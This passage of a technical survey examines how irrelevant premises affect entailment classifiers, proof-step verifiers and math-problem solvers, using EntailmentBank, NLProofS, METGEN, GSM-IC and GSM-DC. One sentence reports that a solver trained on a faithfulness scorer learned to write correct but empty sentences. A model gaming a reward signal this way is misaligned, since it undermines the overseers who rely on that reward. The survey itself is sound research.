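The training data mattered a great deal. The same network scored 86.6% on those articles when trained on long reading-comprehension passages. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, trained a different network on five inference datasets, some with longer premises than MultiNLI's. For short hypotheses, its performance did not fall until premises were much longer than those it had trained on and neared the input limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), where the software starts to cut off the end of the premise.

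Besides adding distractors, a long passage can require the reader to work out who "she" is or to combine remarks from different paragraphs. In *LawngNLI*, Bruno and Roth (2022) separated length from subject matter by giving each hypothesis two premises from the same court case. The short one was the pages that a later judge had cited, and the long one was the full majority opinion, typically about three times as long. On the long premises, the best classifier trained only on short ones was 5 points less accurate than the best trained on long ones. When Bruno and Roth kept only the five paragraphs of the full opinion that best matched the hypothesis by a word-based search score, classifiers did about as well as on the short premises. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from text they didn't need.

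### Scoring one sentence at a time

A more drastic remedy is to never show the classifier a long premise. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, did this for checking summaries. Their method splits the document into sentences D₁ to D_M and the summary into sentences S₁ to S_N, and the classifier gives each pair an entailment score E(Dᵢ, Sⱼ). Each summary sentence keeps the score of its best-supporting document sentence, and the summary gets the average:

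score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ E(Dᵢ, Sⱼ).

In one of their examples, the last of three summary sentences has no support in the document. The classifier gave a 0.91 probability of entailment when it was run on the whole document and summary. When the text was split up, the three summary sentences had best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which exposes the unsupported sentence and lowers the average to 0.67. The error on the whole text was a false acceptance, the opposite of the false neutrals that tautologies caused in 2018.

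How much it helps to split the premise into sentences depends on the classifier. For one trained only on MultiNLI, average balanced accuracy across six datasets rose from 56.4% with whole texts to 70.3% with single sentences. For one also trained on VitaminC, a dataset with contrasting versions of Wikipedia sentences, the average was 72.1% either way. Schuster and colleagues found that splitting premises too long for their classifier's input raised the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) from 0.21 to 0.41. Some of that gain must come from including text that would otherwise not have fit in the input.

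For reasoning steps, splitting has a basic flaw. A step has one conclusion c, so the formula reduces to

v(P) = max E(p, c) over the premises p in P.

Neither premise of the mirror step is enough by itself, so a perfectly accurate classifier would give each a low score, and the maximum would be low even though the step is valid. The same happens with every valid step that needs at least two premises.

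The formula also makes a verifier look robust. Adding a distractor d gives v(P + d) = max(v(P), E(d, c)), which can't be lower than v(P), so no distractor can make the verifier reject a step it had accepted. A distractor can still raise the score of an invalid step if the classifier overrates how well the distractor alone supports that step, and each extra premise is another chance for this error.

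Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured the flaw on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two paragraphs from Wikipedia. The hypothesis stated the correct answer, and the premise was always a pair of paragraphs:

| Premise | Average length in words | Mean entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| both needed paragraphs | 148 | 0.540 |
| one needed paragraph and one distractor | 172 | 0.127 |
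| two distractors | 198 | 0.025 |

Replacing one needed paragraph with a distractor lowered the score by 0.41, but needed paragraphs averaged only about 0.10 when scored separately. The classifier did not cause these low scores, since on questions that a single paragraph answers, needed paragraphs averaged 0.693 and distractors 0.015.

A possible compromise is to score the sentences one by one, join the highest-scoring ones and run the classifier again, as Schuster and colleagues do. On a set of legal contracts, this raised the average F1 score from 0.415 to as much as 0.528. It works only if the needed sentences rank near the top individually, and Kumar's results give reason to doubt that they will. Across three sets of multi-paragraph questions, a needed paragraph outscored a distractor only 52% to 64% of the time when the hypothesis left the answer blank, compared with 50% by chance.

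### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent test of inference classifiers with unneeded premises is *InteGround* (2025). Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues gave two DeBERTa-family classifiers hypotheses that need several pieces of evidence, with either all of that evidence, all of it plus randomly chosen distractors, or only part of it. Some of the material came from EntailmentBank, Dalvi and colleagues' collection of entailment trees. For example, the hypothesis that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer needs three facts, and a typical distractor is "Daylight hours means time during which there is daylight".

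Cheng and colleagues also prompted general-purpose language models to act as judges. The correct verdict is "entailment" in the first two conditions and "not entailment" when evidence is missing. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for EntailmentBank and for MuSiQue, which uses whole paragraphs as evidence.

| Verifier | EntailmentBank: needed | With distractors | Part missing | MuSiQue: needed | With distractors | Part missing |
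|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa xlarge | 87.1 | 87.1 | 79.4 | 47.6 | 49.8 | 94.8 |
| DeBERTa-v2 xxlarge | 76.8 | 75.9 | 83.5 | 43.6 | 26.6 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 97.1 | 34.4 | 48.0 | 51.6 | 84.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7 | 99.4 | 16.8 | 47.6 | 42.4 | 86.6 |

On EntailmentBank, distractors made almost no difference to any of the four verifiers. For the two language models, this is partly because they accept nearly everything. They also accepted most of the incomplete premise sets, probably because they filled the gaps with school science learned in training. The DeBERTa classifiers rejected about four in five incomplete sets, so their stable results are better evidence that they use the premises.

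The larger DeBERTa classifier lost 17 points on MuSiQue while the smaller one lost nothing, so Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that verifiers are relatively robust to redundant evidence overstates the larger one's robustness. Length may be part of the reason, since the MuSiQue paragraphs average over 100 tokens and the EntailmentBank facts about 10, but it doesn't explain why only the larger classifier's score fell. The experiment also provides little evidence about single steps, because the EntailmentBank hypotheses are the roots of whole trees and need 4.5 facts on average.

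Developers still use inference classifiers on reasoning steps and choose the premises fairly crudely. *LCoT-GV* (2026) describes a system that arranges the steps of a long solution into a graph and uses it to judge whether they are correct. To place a new step, the system joins the last five steps of a branch into one text. An inference classifier then labels the new step as entailed or contradicted by that text, even if the step doesn't depend on all five.

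Small classifiers can still be fragile when their input includes unneeded text. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, a classifier that is built on a modern relative of BERT and answers multiple-choice questions about a text rather than classifying inferences. Its accuracy was 60% when the relevant passage came first and 38% when 100 tokens of office boilerplate preceded it, even though no text was cut off. Position may account for part of the drop, since the boilerplate also moved the passage. Fine-tuning on long documents padded with office boilerplate raised accuracy by 28 points over fine-tuning on short texts when the test documents had similar padding. The advantage was 13 points when the padding was encyclopedia sentences, and it disappeared when the padding was text from the other test tasks.

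## The distractor task in EntailmentBank and the step verifiers built for it

EntailmentBank was the first dataset of multi-step entailment trees, and one of its tasks mixes unneeded facts into the input. Dalvi and colleagues built the dataset from multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It has 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps. Three trained students wrote the trees, spending about 20 minutes on each, and a second annotator reviewed every step. The average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps. Half the trees have one or two steps, and the longest have 17.

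The root of each tree is a hypothesis that combines a question and its correct answer in one statement. A solver gets the hypothesis and some facts, and has to build the tree. The three tasks differ in the facts they supply:

- Task 1 supplies only the leaves of the annotators' tree.
- Task 2 supplies the same leaves plus distractors.
- Task 3 supplies a corpus of about 12,000 sentences, from which the solver must first retrieve what it needs.

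### The number and choice of distractors

Dalvi and colleagues' definition of Task 2 mentions 15 to 20 distractors, but their results section describes adding distractors until the input has 30 sentences. Yang and colleagues later put the input at 25 sentences for every question, as does *RLET* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which describes a solver trained on the dataset. An average tree has about 4.4 leaves, so 25 sentences would include about 20 distractors, which roughly fits Dalvi and colleagues' definition but not their results section.

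Dalvi and colleagues don't explain how they chose the distractors. They found candidate facts for the annotators using classifiers trained to recognise relevant sentences, but they don't connect this procedure to Task 2. *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* (Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues, 2023) describes the distractors as "lexically similar", meaning that they share words with the needed facts.

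An example in Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *METGEN*, supports that description. The hypothesis is that a full moon is the moon phase that occurs after a waxing gibbous, and the annotators' tree uses three of the 25 facts:

- "a full moon occurs after a waxing gibbous moon"
- "a full moon is a kind of phase of the moon"
- "a waxing gibbous is a kind of phase of the moon"

The 22 distractors include "the moon orbits the earth", "phase means state" and "occur is similar to appear". Most share a word with the hypothesis or define one of its words, so they are much harder to dismiss than "true is true".

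Some distractors may also be useful. For example, "Type of moon / kind of moon means moon phase" could reasonably appear in a tree for this hypothesis. The hypothesis also arguably follows without the third of the annotators' facts. Annotators were instructed to include everything a young child would need to know, so a tree may contain leaves that are not strictly needed to support its hypothesis.

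### Scoring a tree

Dalvi and colleagues score a solver's tree by comparing it with the annotators' tree. An alignment procedure first matches each intermediate node in the solver's tree to the node in the annotators' tree that rests on the most similar set of leaves. The similarity of two sets A and B is the number of leaves they share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

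The leaf score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the solver's leaves that are in the annotators' tree and R is the share of the annotators' leaves that the solver used. A step counts as right only if its premises exactly match those of the corresponding step in the annotators' tree, and the step score is the F1 over all steps. An intermediate conclusion counts as right if its similarity to the annotators' version, measured with the learned metric BLEURT, is high enough. A tree is perfect if all its leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions are right.

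The volcano tree shows how a distractor affects these scores. Its first step derives a new sentence from sentences 2 and 5, and its second combines that sentence with sentence 4 to reach the hypothesis. Suppose the solver uses sentence 3, a distractor, in place of sentence 5. Two of the three leaves in the solver's tree are right, so the leaf F1 is 0.67. The first step is wrong, but the second still has the right premises after alignment, so the step F1 is 0.5 and the tree does not count as perfect.

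### What the distractors cost in 2021

The first solver for these tasks, EntailmentWriter, was a version of the language model T5 with 11 billion parameters that wrote the whole tree in one pass. Dalvi and colleagues report these test results, in per cent:

| Measure | Needed facts only | With distractors | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf F1 | 99.0 | 89.1 | 39.9 |
| All leaves right | 89.4 | 48.8 | 3.8 |
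| Step F1 | 51.5 | 41.4 | 7.4 |
| All steps right | 38.2 | 27.7 | 2.9 |
| Perfect trees | 35.3 | 25.6 | 2.9 |

The scores in the last column are low partly because the corpus search found only 66.1% of the needed sentences on average.

Distractors cut the share of trees with all the right leaves by 41 percentage points, but the share of perfect trees by only 10. The main reason is that most of the trees whose leaves the solver got wrong because of distractors would have been wrong anyway. It rarely got long trees right even without distractors, and with them it found all the leaves for only 5.9% of trees with six or more steps, compared with 87.4% of one-step trees.

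With distractors, 79.3% of the one-step trees were perfect, compared with 17.9% of the two-step trees and none of the 52 three-step trees. By these figures, about 69 of the 87 perfect trees had a single step, so little of the perfect-tree score comes from multi-step reasoning. In a one-step tree, the conclusion is the hypothesis already given in the input, so the solver only has to pick the right facts. Task 2 was therefore mostly a test of selecting premises for one inference, at least for this solver.

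### Valid trees that count as wrong

Apart from reordering, the scoring counts only the annotators' tree as correct. This undercounts valid trees, because the same leaves can often support the hypothesis in several ways. If the annotators combined three facts in one step, and the solver combined two of them first and then added the third, the solver gets a leaf F1 of 100% and a step F1 of 0%. When Dalvi and colleagues judged 50 Task 1 trees by hand, they accepted 58%, compared with about 35% for the automatic score.

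Hong and colleagues had three students judge trees for 100 Task 2 questions. The students judged 26% of the trees from a smaller version of EntailmentWriter to be valid, compared with 21% by the automatic score. For Hong and colleagues' own system, METGEN, the figures were 39% and 27%. The undercount is larger for METGEN partly because all its steps have exactly two premises, so it can never match the 26% of test trees that include a step with more. Small differences between systems on the automatic score therefore don't mean much.

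The scoring can also give too much credit to a step that uses a distractor. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the solver combines a needed fact with a distractor, draws a conclusion that doesn't follow, and then uses it to reach the hypothesis. The step F1 is correctly 0, but the F1 for intermediate conclusions is a perfect 1.0. This happens because the alignment matches both of the solver's conclusions to the hypothesis, the procedure doesn't penalize duplicates, and the hypothesis counts as a conclusion even though the solver only copied it from the input.

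### Steps that borrow facts they don't cite

Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from imperfect trees to find out why the trees failed, and judged 30 correct and 13 nearly correct. Of the 57 faulty steps, 41% repeated a premise and 12% had a correct conclusion that was irrelevant or differed from the annotators'. In the remaining 47%, or roughly 27 steps, the conclusion didn't follow from the cited premises because it used information from elsewhere in the input.

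Yang and colleagues give an example in which the hypothesis is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. EntailmentWriter generated a step from two premises, that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a moon phase occurs 28 days after its last occurrence. The step's conclusion was that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2. Neither premise contains a date in June, but 28 days after June 2 is June 30, the date in the hypothesis, and the hypothesis was part of EntailmentWriter's input when it generated the step.

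As Liu and colleagues point out, errors like this are possible because a solver that writes the whole tree at once has the full input available at every step. They can occur without distractors, since a step can take information from the hypothesis or from a needed fact that it should have cited. Dalvi and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 steps came from trees with distractors.

A verifier that sees only the cited premises is well placed to catch these errors. Suppose the input contains the mirror premise, the light premise and the wall premise, and the solver writes a step that cites only the last two:

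`light premise & wall premise -> a light wave that hits a mirror will be reflected`

In the notation that Mukherjee and colleagues use to define supporting sets,

- F(c | light, wall) = 0
- F(c | mirror, light, wall) = 1.

A verifier given the whole input could correctly answer that the conclusion follows, but would miss that the step cites the wrong premises. If it is given only the cited premises, the correct answer is that the conclusion does not follow. The verifier can still get this wrong by supplying the missing fact from background knowledge, as the language models tested by Cheng and colleagues seem to have done on most incomplete sets of science facts.

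### The verifier in NLProofS

Yang and colleagues built such a verifier into NLProofS, the system from *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*. The solver is a version of T5 that writes one step at a time from the hypothesis, all the facts and the proof so far. The verifier, the RoBERTa classifier described earlier, reads only one step, with the premises shuffled so that their position carries no information about whether the step is valid.

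Training a classifier requires invalid steps as well as valid ones, and EntailmentBank has only valid ones. Yang and colleagues therefore made artificial negative examples by damaging valid steps in three ways. They removed one or more premises, replaced a premise with a distractor from the same input, or replaced the conclusion with a copy of one of the premises. To choose the replacement distractor, they used BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words. Applied to the mirror step, the method would give training examples like these (BM25 would probably choose a distractor closer in wording than the wall premise):

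| Premises | Conclusion | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| mirror + light | light that hits a mirror is reflected | valid |
| light | light that hits a mirror is reflected | invalid |
| light + wall | light that hits a mirror is reflected | invalid |
| mirror + light | a mirror is a kind of reflective object | invalid |
| mirror + light + wall | light that hits a mirror is reflected | not in the training data |

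The examples in the two middle rows train the verifier to lower its score when a needed premise is missing, so they directly train it for a large removal drop and a large replacement drop. The copied premise, by contrast, does follow from itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such a step is technically valid but not useful, so the verifier's score partly measures usefulness.

The last row matters most for distractor tests. The procedure never adds a distractor to an otherwise intact step, and distractors chosen by BM25 appear only in steps labelled invalid. The verifier could therefore learn to treat an out-of-place premise as a sign of invalidity. This shortcut would help it on the training data but lower its score for a valid step with an unneeded premise. Yang and colleagues didn't test for the shortcut, so it is unknown whether the verifier learned it.

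Some of the artificial labels are probably wrong, too. The procedure labels a step invalid after removing a premise, even if that premise was redundant and the step is still valid.

During the search, NLProofS scores each step by averaging the verifier's score with the solver's confidence, and a whole proof gets the score of its weakest step. Suppose the verifier gives two steps 0.9 and 0.4, and the solver's confidence in them is 0.8 and 0.9. The step scores are then 0.85 and 0.65, so the proof gets 0.65, even though the verifier's score of 0.4 means the second step is more likely invalid than valid. The distractors are in the solver's input but not the verifier's, so they can still affect the combined score through the solver's confidence.

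The search starts from a proof that the solver writes on its own. It then repeatedly picks part of a proof, has the solver propose further steps, and keeps those that raise the score of some conclusion. It stops when no proposed step raises a score.

### What removing the verifier costs

Yang and colleagues removed parts of NLProofS to see how much each contributed. They ran the tests on Task 2 and on RuleTaker, a dataset of simple artificial sentences in which some hypotheses are false or unprovable. The scores are percentages of perfect trees for EntailmentBank and of correct proofs for RuleTaker:

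| Version | EntailmentBank, Task 2 | RuleTaker |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33.3 | 99.2 |
| Without the verifier's score | 31.9 | 91.4 |
| Without the solver's score | 29.7 | 99.0 |
| Without search or verifier | 31.8 | 84.2 |

On EntailmentBank, removing the verifier's score lowered performance by only 1.4 points, about the standard deviation between training runs. On RuleTaker, performance on proofs fell by 7.8 points, and the share of correct answers (proved, disproved or neither) fell from 99.3% to 67.0%. Yang and colleagues think this happens because a solver trained only on valid steps learns to give them high scores but doesn't learn to give invalid steps low scores. Every EntailmentBank hypothesis is provable, so a system can do fairly well without rejecting a hypothesis.

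The small effect on EntailmentBank also reflects the scoring, since correcting one invalid step raises the score only if the entire tree then matches the annotators'. People judged 100 steps from each system and found 43% valid for EntailmentWriter, 65% for NLProofS without search or verifier, and 77% for the full system. These judgments are better evidence that the verifier helps, although the 12-point difference between the two versions of NLProofS is borderline with samples of this size, and part of it may come from the search.

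Most of the remaining errors came from the solver. On the validation questions, Yang and colleagues gave the verifier access to the annotators' steps so that it always scored them 1, and the share of perfect trees rose by only 0.8 points. Adding the annotators' steps to the solver's proposals instead raised it by 29.2 points. Making both changes added another 8.9 points, so a better verifier helps more when the solver proposes better steps.

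Distractors appeared to help in another experiment, where Yang and colleagues used the proof scores to separate true hypotheses from false ones. The test set came from *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, which made the false cases by pairing one question's facts with another question's hypothesis. The chance that a true hypothesis outscored a false one was 82.4% with only the needed facts and 90.9% with distractors. But Yang and colleagues warn that the false hypotheses are easy to spot because they share very few words with the facts. The distractors probably strengthen this cue, because they resemble the true hypothesis.

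### METGEN filters the facts first

METGEN handles the same task by limiting which facts the solver can use. Its controller scores each fact's relevance to the hypothesis from 0 to 1, removes facts that score below 0.001, and selects promising pairs from the rest. A separate module reads only the chosen pair and writes the conclusion, so it can't use a third fact. Other modules work backwards, taking the hypothesis and one fact and writing the missing premise.

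After each step, the controller scores the new state of the proof, meaning the target and the facts still available:

state score = λ × (mean relevance of the facts) + (1 − λ) × (score for the state as a whole),

where λ is a weight learned in training. Hong and colleagues designed the first term to favour states with fewer distractors, so an irrelevant fact lowers the score even if every step so far is valid. That makes sense for guiding a search, but it would be a mistake in a verifier whose job is to decide whether a conclusion follows. The controller is not purely a relevance filter, however, because its training also teaches it to rank states with a correct conclusion above states with an incorrect one.

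The controller is essential when there are distractors. Hong and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule that preferred facts similar in wording and meaning to the hypothesis. The share of perfect trees fell from 37.0% to 28.8% with only the needed facts, and from 28.0% to 3.2% with distractors.

Restricting METGEN's modules to two premises nearly eliminated steps that omit a premise available in the input. Human judges found this error in 17% of EntailmentWriter's Task 2 steps and 2% of METGEN's. The share of valid steps was 38% for EntailmentWriter and 70% for METGEN.

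METGEN hides the other facts from the module that writes the conclusion, so the conclusion can't borrow from them. NLProofS gives its solver everything, including the hypothesis, and uses the verifier to reject bad steps. Yang and colleagues preferred to include the hypothesis because solvers without it tend to write valid steps that don't help to prove it. On Task 2, 33.3% of NLProofS's trees were perfect, against 28.0% of METGEN's, but METGEN's restriction to two-premise steps lowers its score.

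### Later results on Task 2

Two later systems use solvers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The first, Liu and colleagues' RLET, chooses two sentences at a time and has a separate filter for distractors. In training, each step received a reward of 1 if its premises matched those of the corresponding step in the annotators' tree, and −1 otherwise.

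In *SEER*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) penalized steps whose conclusions the final tree never uses by only −0.5, and kept the −1 penalty for erroneous steps. They argue that an unused step is harmless exploration, and that punishing it like an error discourages the solver from trying new steps. Both systems compute rewards by comparing the solver's steps with the annotators' tree, so neither needs a verifier to judge whether a step is valid.

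The table gives Task 2 results in per cent. SEER's figures are from a leaderboard, Wizwand's *Entailment Tree Generation on EntailmentBank Task 2 (Distractors)*.

| System | Year | All leaves right | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter (11 billion parameters) | 2021 | 48.8 | 25.6 |
| METGEN | 2022 | 48.6 | 28.0 |
| NLProofS | 2022 | 58.8 | 33.3 |
| RLET | 2022 | 39.0 | 25.7 |
| SEER | 2024 | 53.5 | 34.7 |

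SEER gets the most trees entirely right, but NLProofS more often picks exactly the right facts. SEER leads because it is better at arranging the facts into steps. It gets every step right in 39.7% of trees, compared with 34.4% for NLProofS.

These solvers are small and old by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to how today's language models handle distractors. The large general-purpose models they were compared with are also old. Chen and colleagues compared SEER with GPT-4, which dates from 2023. In 2022, Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-3 and Codex with seven worked examples. GPT-3 produced perfect trees for 12.3% of the validation questions and Codex for 14.4%, compared with 37.1% for NLProofS.

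*Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) splits EntailmentBank's trees into single steps and uses each as a separate inference problem, with the annotators' premises and no distractors. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 test gave verifiers distractors along with the facts for a whole tree, rather than the premises of a single step.

### The verifier never faces the distractors

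In Task 2, the solver has to handle the distractors, and the verifier in NLProofS receives only the premises that the solver selects. If the solver selects only the needed premises, the verifier receives no distractors, so a good score for the whole system can't show how the verifier would score a step that contains one. If the solver adds an unneeded premise to an otherwise valid step, the verifier does receive a distractor, but Yang and colleagues don't report its scores for such steps separately.

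The nearest measurement comes from Sprague and colleagues, who tested systems for ranking pairs of premises. Given the conclusion of a step, each system had to rank the pair that produced it above pairs with one or two wrong premises. Scores were the average of 1/rank for the right pair, so a system that always put that pair first would score 1. A trained ranker scored 0.78 and BM25 scored 0.47. Three methods based on sentence embeddings, which represent sentences as lists of numbers, scored between 0.46 and 0.54. These three were especially poor at separating the right pairs from pairs that combined one needed premise with an irrelevant one, because the scores they gave to the two groups overlapped heavily.

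Sprague and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write a set of two-premise steps covering 14 kinds of reasoning, with altered versions in which irrelevant facts replaced one or both premises. Both experiments test whether a system can identify the premises that support a step, but they always replace a needed premise rather than add an unneeded one to a complete set.

EntailmentBank already contains most of the material for the missing test. A researcher could add one Task 2 distractor to each of the 1,109 steps in the test trees and measure how the score changes, then do the same with versions that lack a needed premise. Other leaves of the same tree would make harder distractors, since they are relevant to the hypothesis but not to the step. People would first have to check the added sentences, because one like the sentence about kinds of moon could replace the missing premise. They would also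 have to check the original steps for unneeded premises, as Weir and colleagues' annotators later did for steps of this kind.

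## Grade-school maths problems with irrelevant facts

The best-known distractor experiments use word problems for schoolchildren, and almost all of them test solvers. Only one of the experiments below involves a verifier, a process reward model that guides the solver's search. The solvers' mistakes still matter because they are examples of the steps a verifier has to catch.

### One extra sentence

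Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, started this line of work with a dataset called GSM-IC. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, and added one sentence to each. In one problem, Jeanne wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, and she has 5 tickets. The added sentence is "Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day." The question is how many more tickets she should buy, and the answer is still 5 + 4 + 4 − 5 = 8. (The distractor's number happens to equal the answer, so a solver that merely copied it would get full marks.)

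The sentences come from templates that vary three features:

- *Topic.* The sentence is either close to the problem's subject or about something else, such as a person's shoe size.
- *Names.* The person in it is either connected to a character ("Jeanne's neighbor") or a stranger.
- *Size of the number.* A number a is "in range" if the problem or its solution contains some number b with 1/10 ≤ a/b ≤ 10.

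The combinations gave 58,052 problems, and Shi and colleagues ran their tests on a random 4,000. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the solutions unchanged. They report two kinds of accuracy:

micro accuracy = (problems solved) / (all problems)

macro accuracy = (original problems solved in every version) / (all original problems)

Macro accuracy is very demanding, since each original problem has about 40 versions in the sample and one error among them counts as failing the whole problem.

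The solver was code-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The table shows its accuracy in per cent under four ways of prompting. In "least-to-most" prompting, the model first splits the problem into smaller questions. Two of the columns use the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions."

| Prompt | No distractor | Distractor (micro) | With instruction (micro) | Distractor (macro) | With instruction (macro) |
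|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example with steps | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 18.0 | 25.0 |
| Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Steps, no worked example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The instruction recovered about a quarter of the loss for the first prompt and less for the others. A worked example that contained an irrelevant fact helped about as much, raising micro accuracy for the first prompt from 72.4% to 76.8%.

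The drops are probably somewhat inflated. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompts had already solved, so the accuracy without distractors includes some lucky successes that any change of wording might have undone. They also did not test a version with a harmless extra sentence. The comparisons between kinds of distractor avoid both problems. With the first prompt, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not. Names made a smaller difference (68.3% for connected people, 76.6% for strangers), and the size of the number made the smallest (70.2% in range, 74.6% out of range).

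When the solver wrote 20 solutions per problem, a majority vote raised the first prompt's accuracy to 88.1%, but at least one of the 20 reached the right answer for 99.7% of the problems. A perfect verifier that picked the best of the 20 could therefore have recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

### Correct sums with the wrong number

Distracted solvers often do their arithmetic correctly. An example comes from Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, who tested solvers on problems in Bangla. Shortened and in English, the problem is:

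Jean has 30 lollipops. Her younger sister has 18. Jean eats 2 and packs the rest in bags of 2. How many bags does she fill?

The right solution is 30 − 2 = 28 and 28 ÷ 2 = 14. Qwen 3 8B, a small reasoning model, counted the sister's lollipops as Jean's and answered 23. Written out as steps, its solution looks like this:

| Step | Is the arithmetic right? | Does it follow from its premises? | Do the facts it takes from the problem bear on the question? |
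|---|---|---|---|
| Jean has 30 + 18 = 48 lollipops | yes | no | no (the sister's 18) |
| After eating 2, she has 48 − 2 = 46 | yes | yes | yes |
| She fills 46 ÷ 2 = 23 bags | yes | yes | yes |

A verifier that checks only arithmetic accepts the whole solution. A verifier that checks whether the sister's lollipops are relevant to the question rejects the first step. So does one that checks whether the conclusion follows, because nothing in the problem indicates that Jean gets her sister's lollipops.

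The last two checks give different results if the solver words the first step differently. "Jean and her sister have 30 + 18 = 48 lollipops together" is true and follows from its premises. The next step, that they have 46 left after Jean eats 2, also follows. The logical error is now in the last step, where Jean packs lollipops that aren't hers. A verifier that scores whether conclusions follow should accept the first two steps and reject the third, whereas a relevance check still flags the first. But the relevance check would also flag that step if the solver never used the joint total and went on to the right answer of 14, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the verifier is for.

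Some existing verifiers don't check for relevance. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a language model to judge each step on "logic + math + consistency with Problem", and the joint total of 48 passes on all three. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a similar scorer checked only whether each sentence was faithful to the given context, and the solver trained on its scores learned to write correct sentences that added nothing.

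A verifier that only checks where the numbers came from can also miss errors. In one of Shi and colleagues' problems, an $8 bar of soap lasts Maria two months, and the distractor is that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. A year's soap costs 8 × 12 ÷ 2 = $48. With least-to-most prompting, the solver used the neighbour's 10 months and got $960. With the worked-example prompt, it repeated the sentence about the neighbour but didn't use the 10 months, and calculated 8 × 12 = $96, as if a bar lasted one month.

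### A graph with a known solution

To check relevance automatically, a program has to know which facts a problem needs. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, arranged this by generating the problems themselves. Their dataset, GSM-DC, starts from a graph and turns it into text:

1. A program draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow runs from a quantity to another that depends on it. The graph has no loops. The program picks a quantity to ask about and puts the quantities it depends on in an order that allows each to be calculated from earlier ones. This is the solution path.
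2. The program adds distractor nodes. Arrows can run from the solution path to a distractor but never back, so the answer can't depend on a distractor.
3. Templates turn every node into a sentence, and the program shuffles the needed and unneeded sentences together.
4. A second program reads the solver's solution and compares it with the path.

One of their problems asks how many meat markets the Arts Campus has. The solution path has three quantities:

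- The Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets.
- The Science Park has 1 more Zion market than that, so 4.
- The Arts Campus has 4 times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion markets, so 16.

The final answer is 1 because all arithmetic in GSM-DC is modulo 5, so only the remainder after division by 5 counts. One distractor is the separate fact that the Engineering Campus has 4 T&T supermarkets. The other is that the number of seafood supermarkets on the Arts Campus is the sum of all three needed quantities. This second distractor is much harder to dismiss than a neighbour's bus ride, and a solver could calculate it correctly without getting closer to the answer.

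The checking program gives a score of 0 or 1 for each of path accuracy, step accuracy and the final answer. Path accuracy is 1 if the solution includes every quantity it needs and no others, with the right dependencies, even if the arithmetic is wrong. Step accuracy also requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the solution has already defined. A solution that calculated the number of seafood supermarkets would fail on path accuracy even if its final answer were right, just as the lollipop total failed the relevance check.

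This program is a step verifier, and a nearly ideal one for its own problems. It works only because it has the graph and the solvers write in a fixed format.

### More distractors and longer paths

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested six language models, including Grok-3-Beta and GPT-4.1, on problems with 1 to 15 distractors and 2 to 5 steps. All six became less accurate as the number of distractors rose. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy dropped from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's dropped from 26% to 2%.

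They also report that distractors do more harm on longer paths, and they model the error rate as proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to about 0.49 on five-step ones. An exponent of 0.49 can't hold across the whole range, because it would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, between one distractor and fifteen. Grok-3-Beta's error rate only rose from 57% to 81%, which implies an exponent of about 0.13.

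GPT-4.1 failed on 74% of five-step problems with a single distractor, probably not only because of the distractor. The modular arithmetic and the strict format are also likely causes, and final-answer accuracy stayed relatively high throughout. Extra distractors also make the problem longer, and the experiment has no control with harmless text of the same length.

### Training with distractors and searching with a reward model

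Yang, Huang and colleagues next trained a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, on 30,000 GSM-DC problems with up to 15 steps, varying how many distractors the training problems contained. They then used a process reward model to guide the trained solvers. The solver proposes several continuations of its solution, the reward model scores them, and the solver extends only the best ones. The table shows step accuracy in per cent, with the reward model used only in the last column.

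| Distractors in training | No distractors, up to 15 steps | Distractors, up to 15 steps | Distractors, 16–22 steps | Distractors, 16–22 steps, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.3 | 19.1 |

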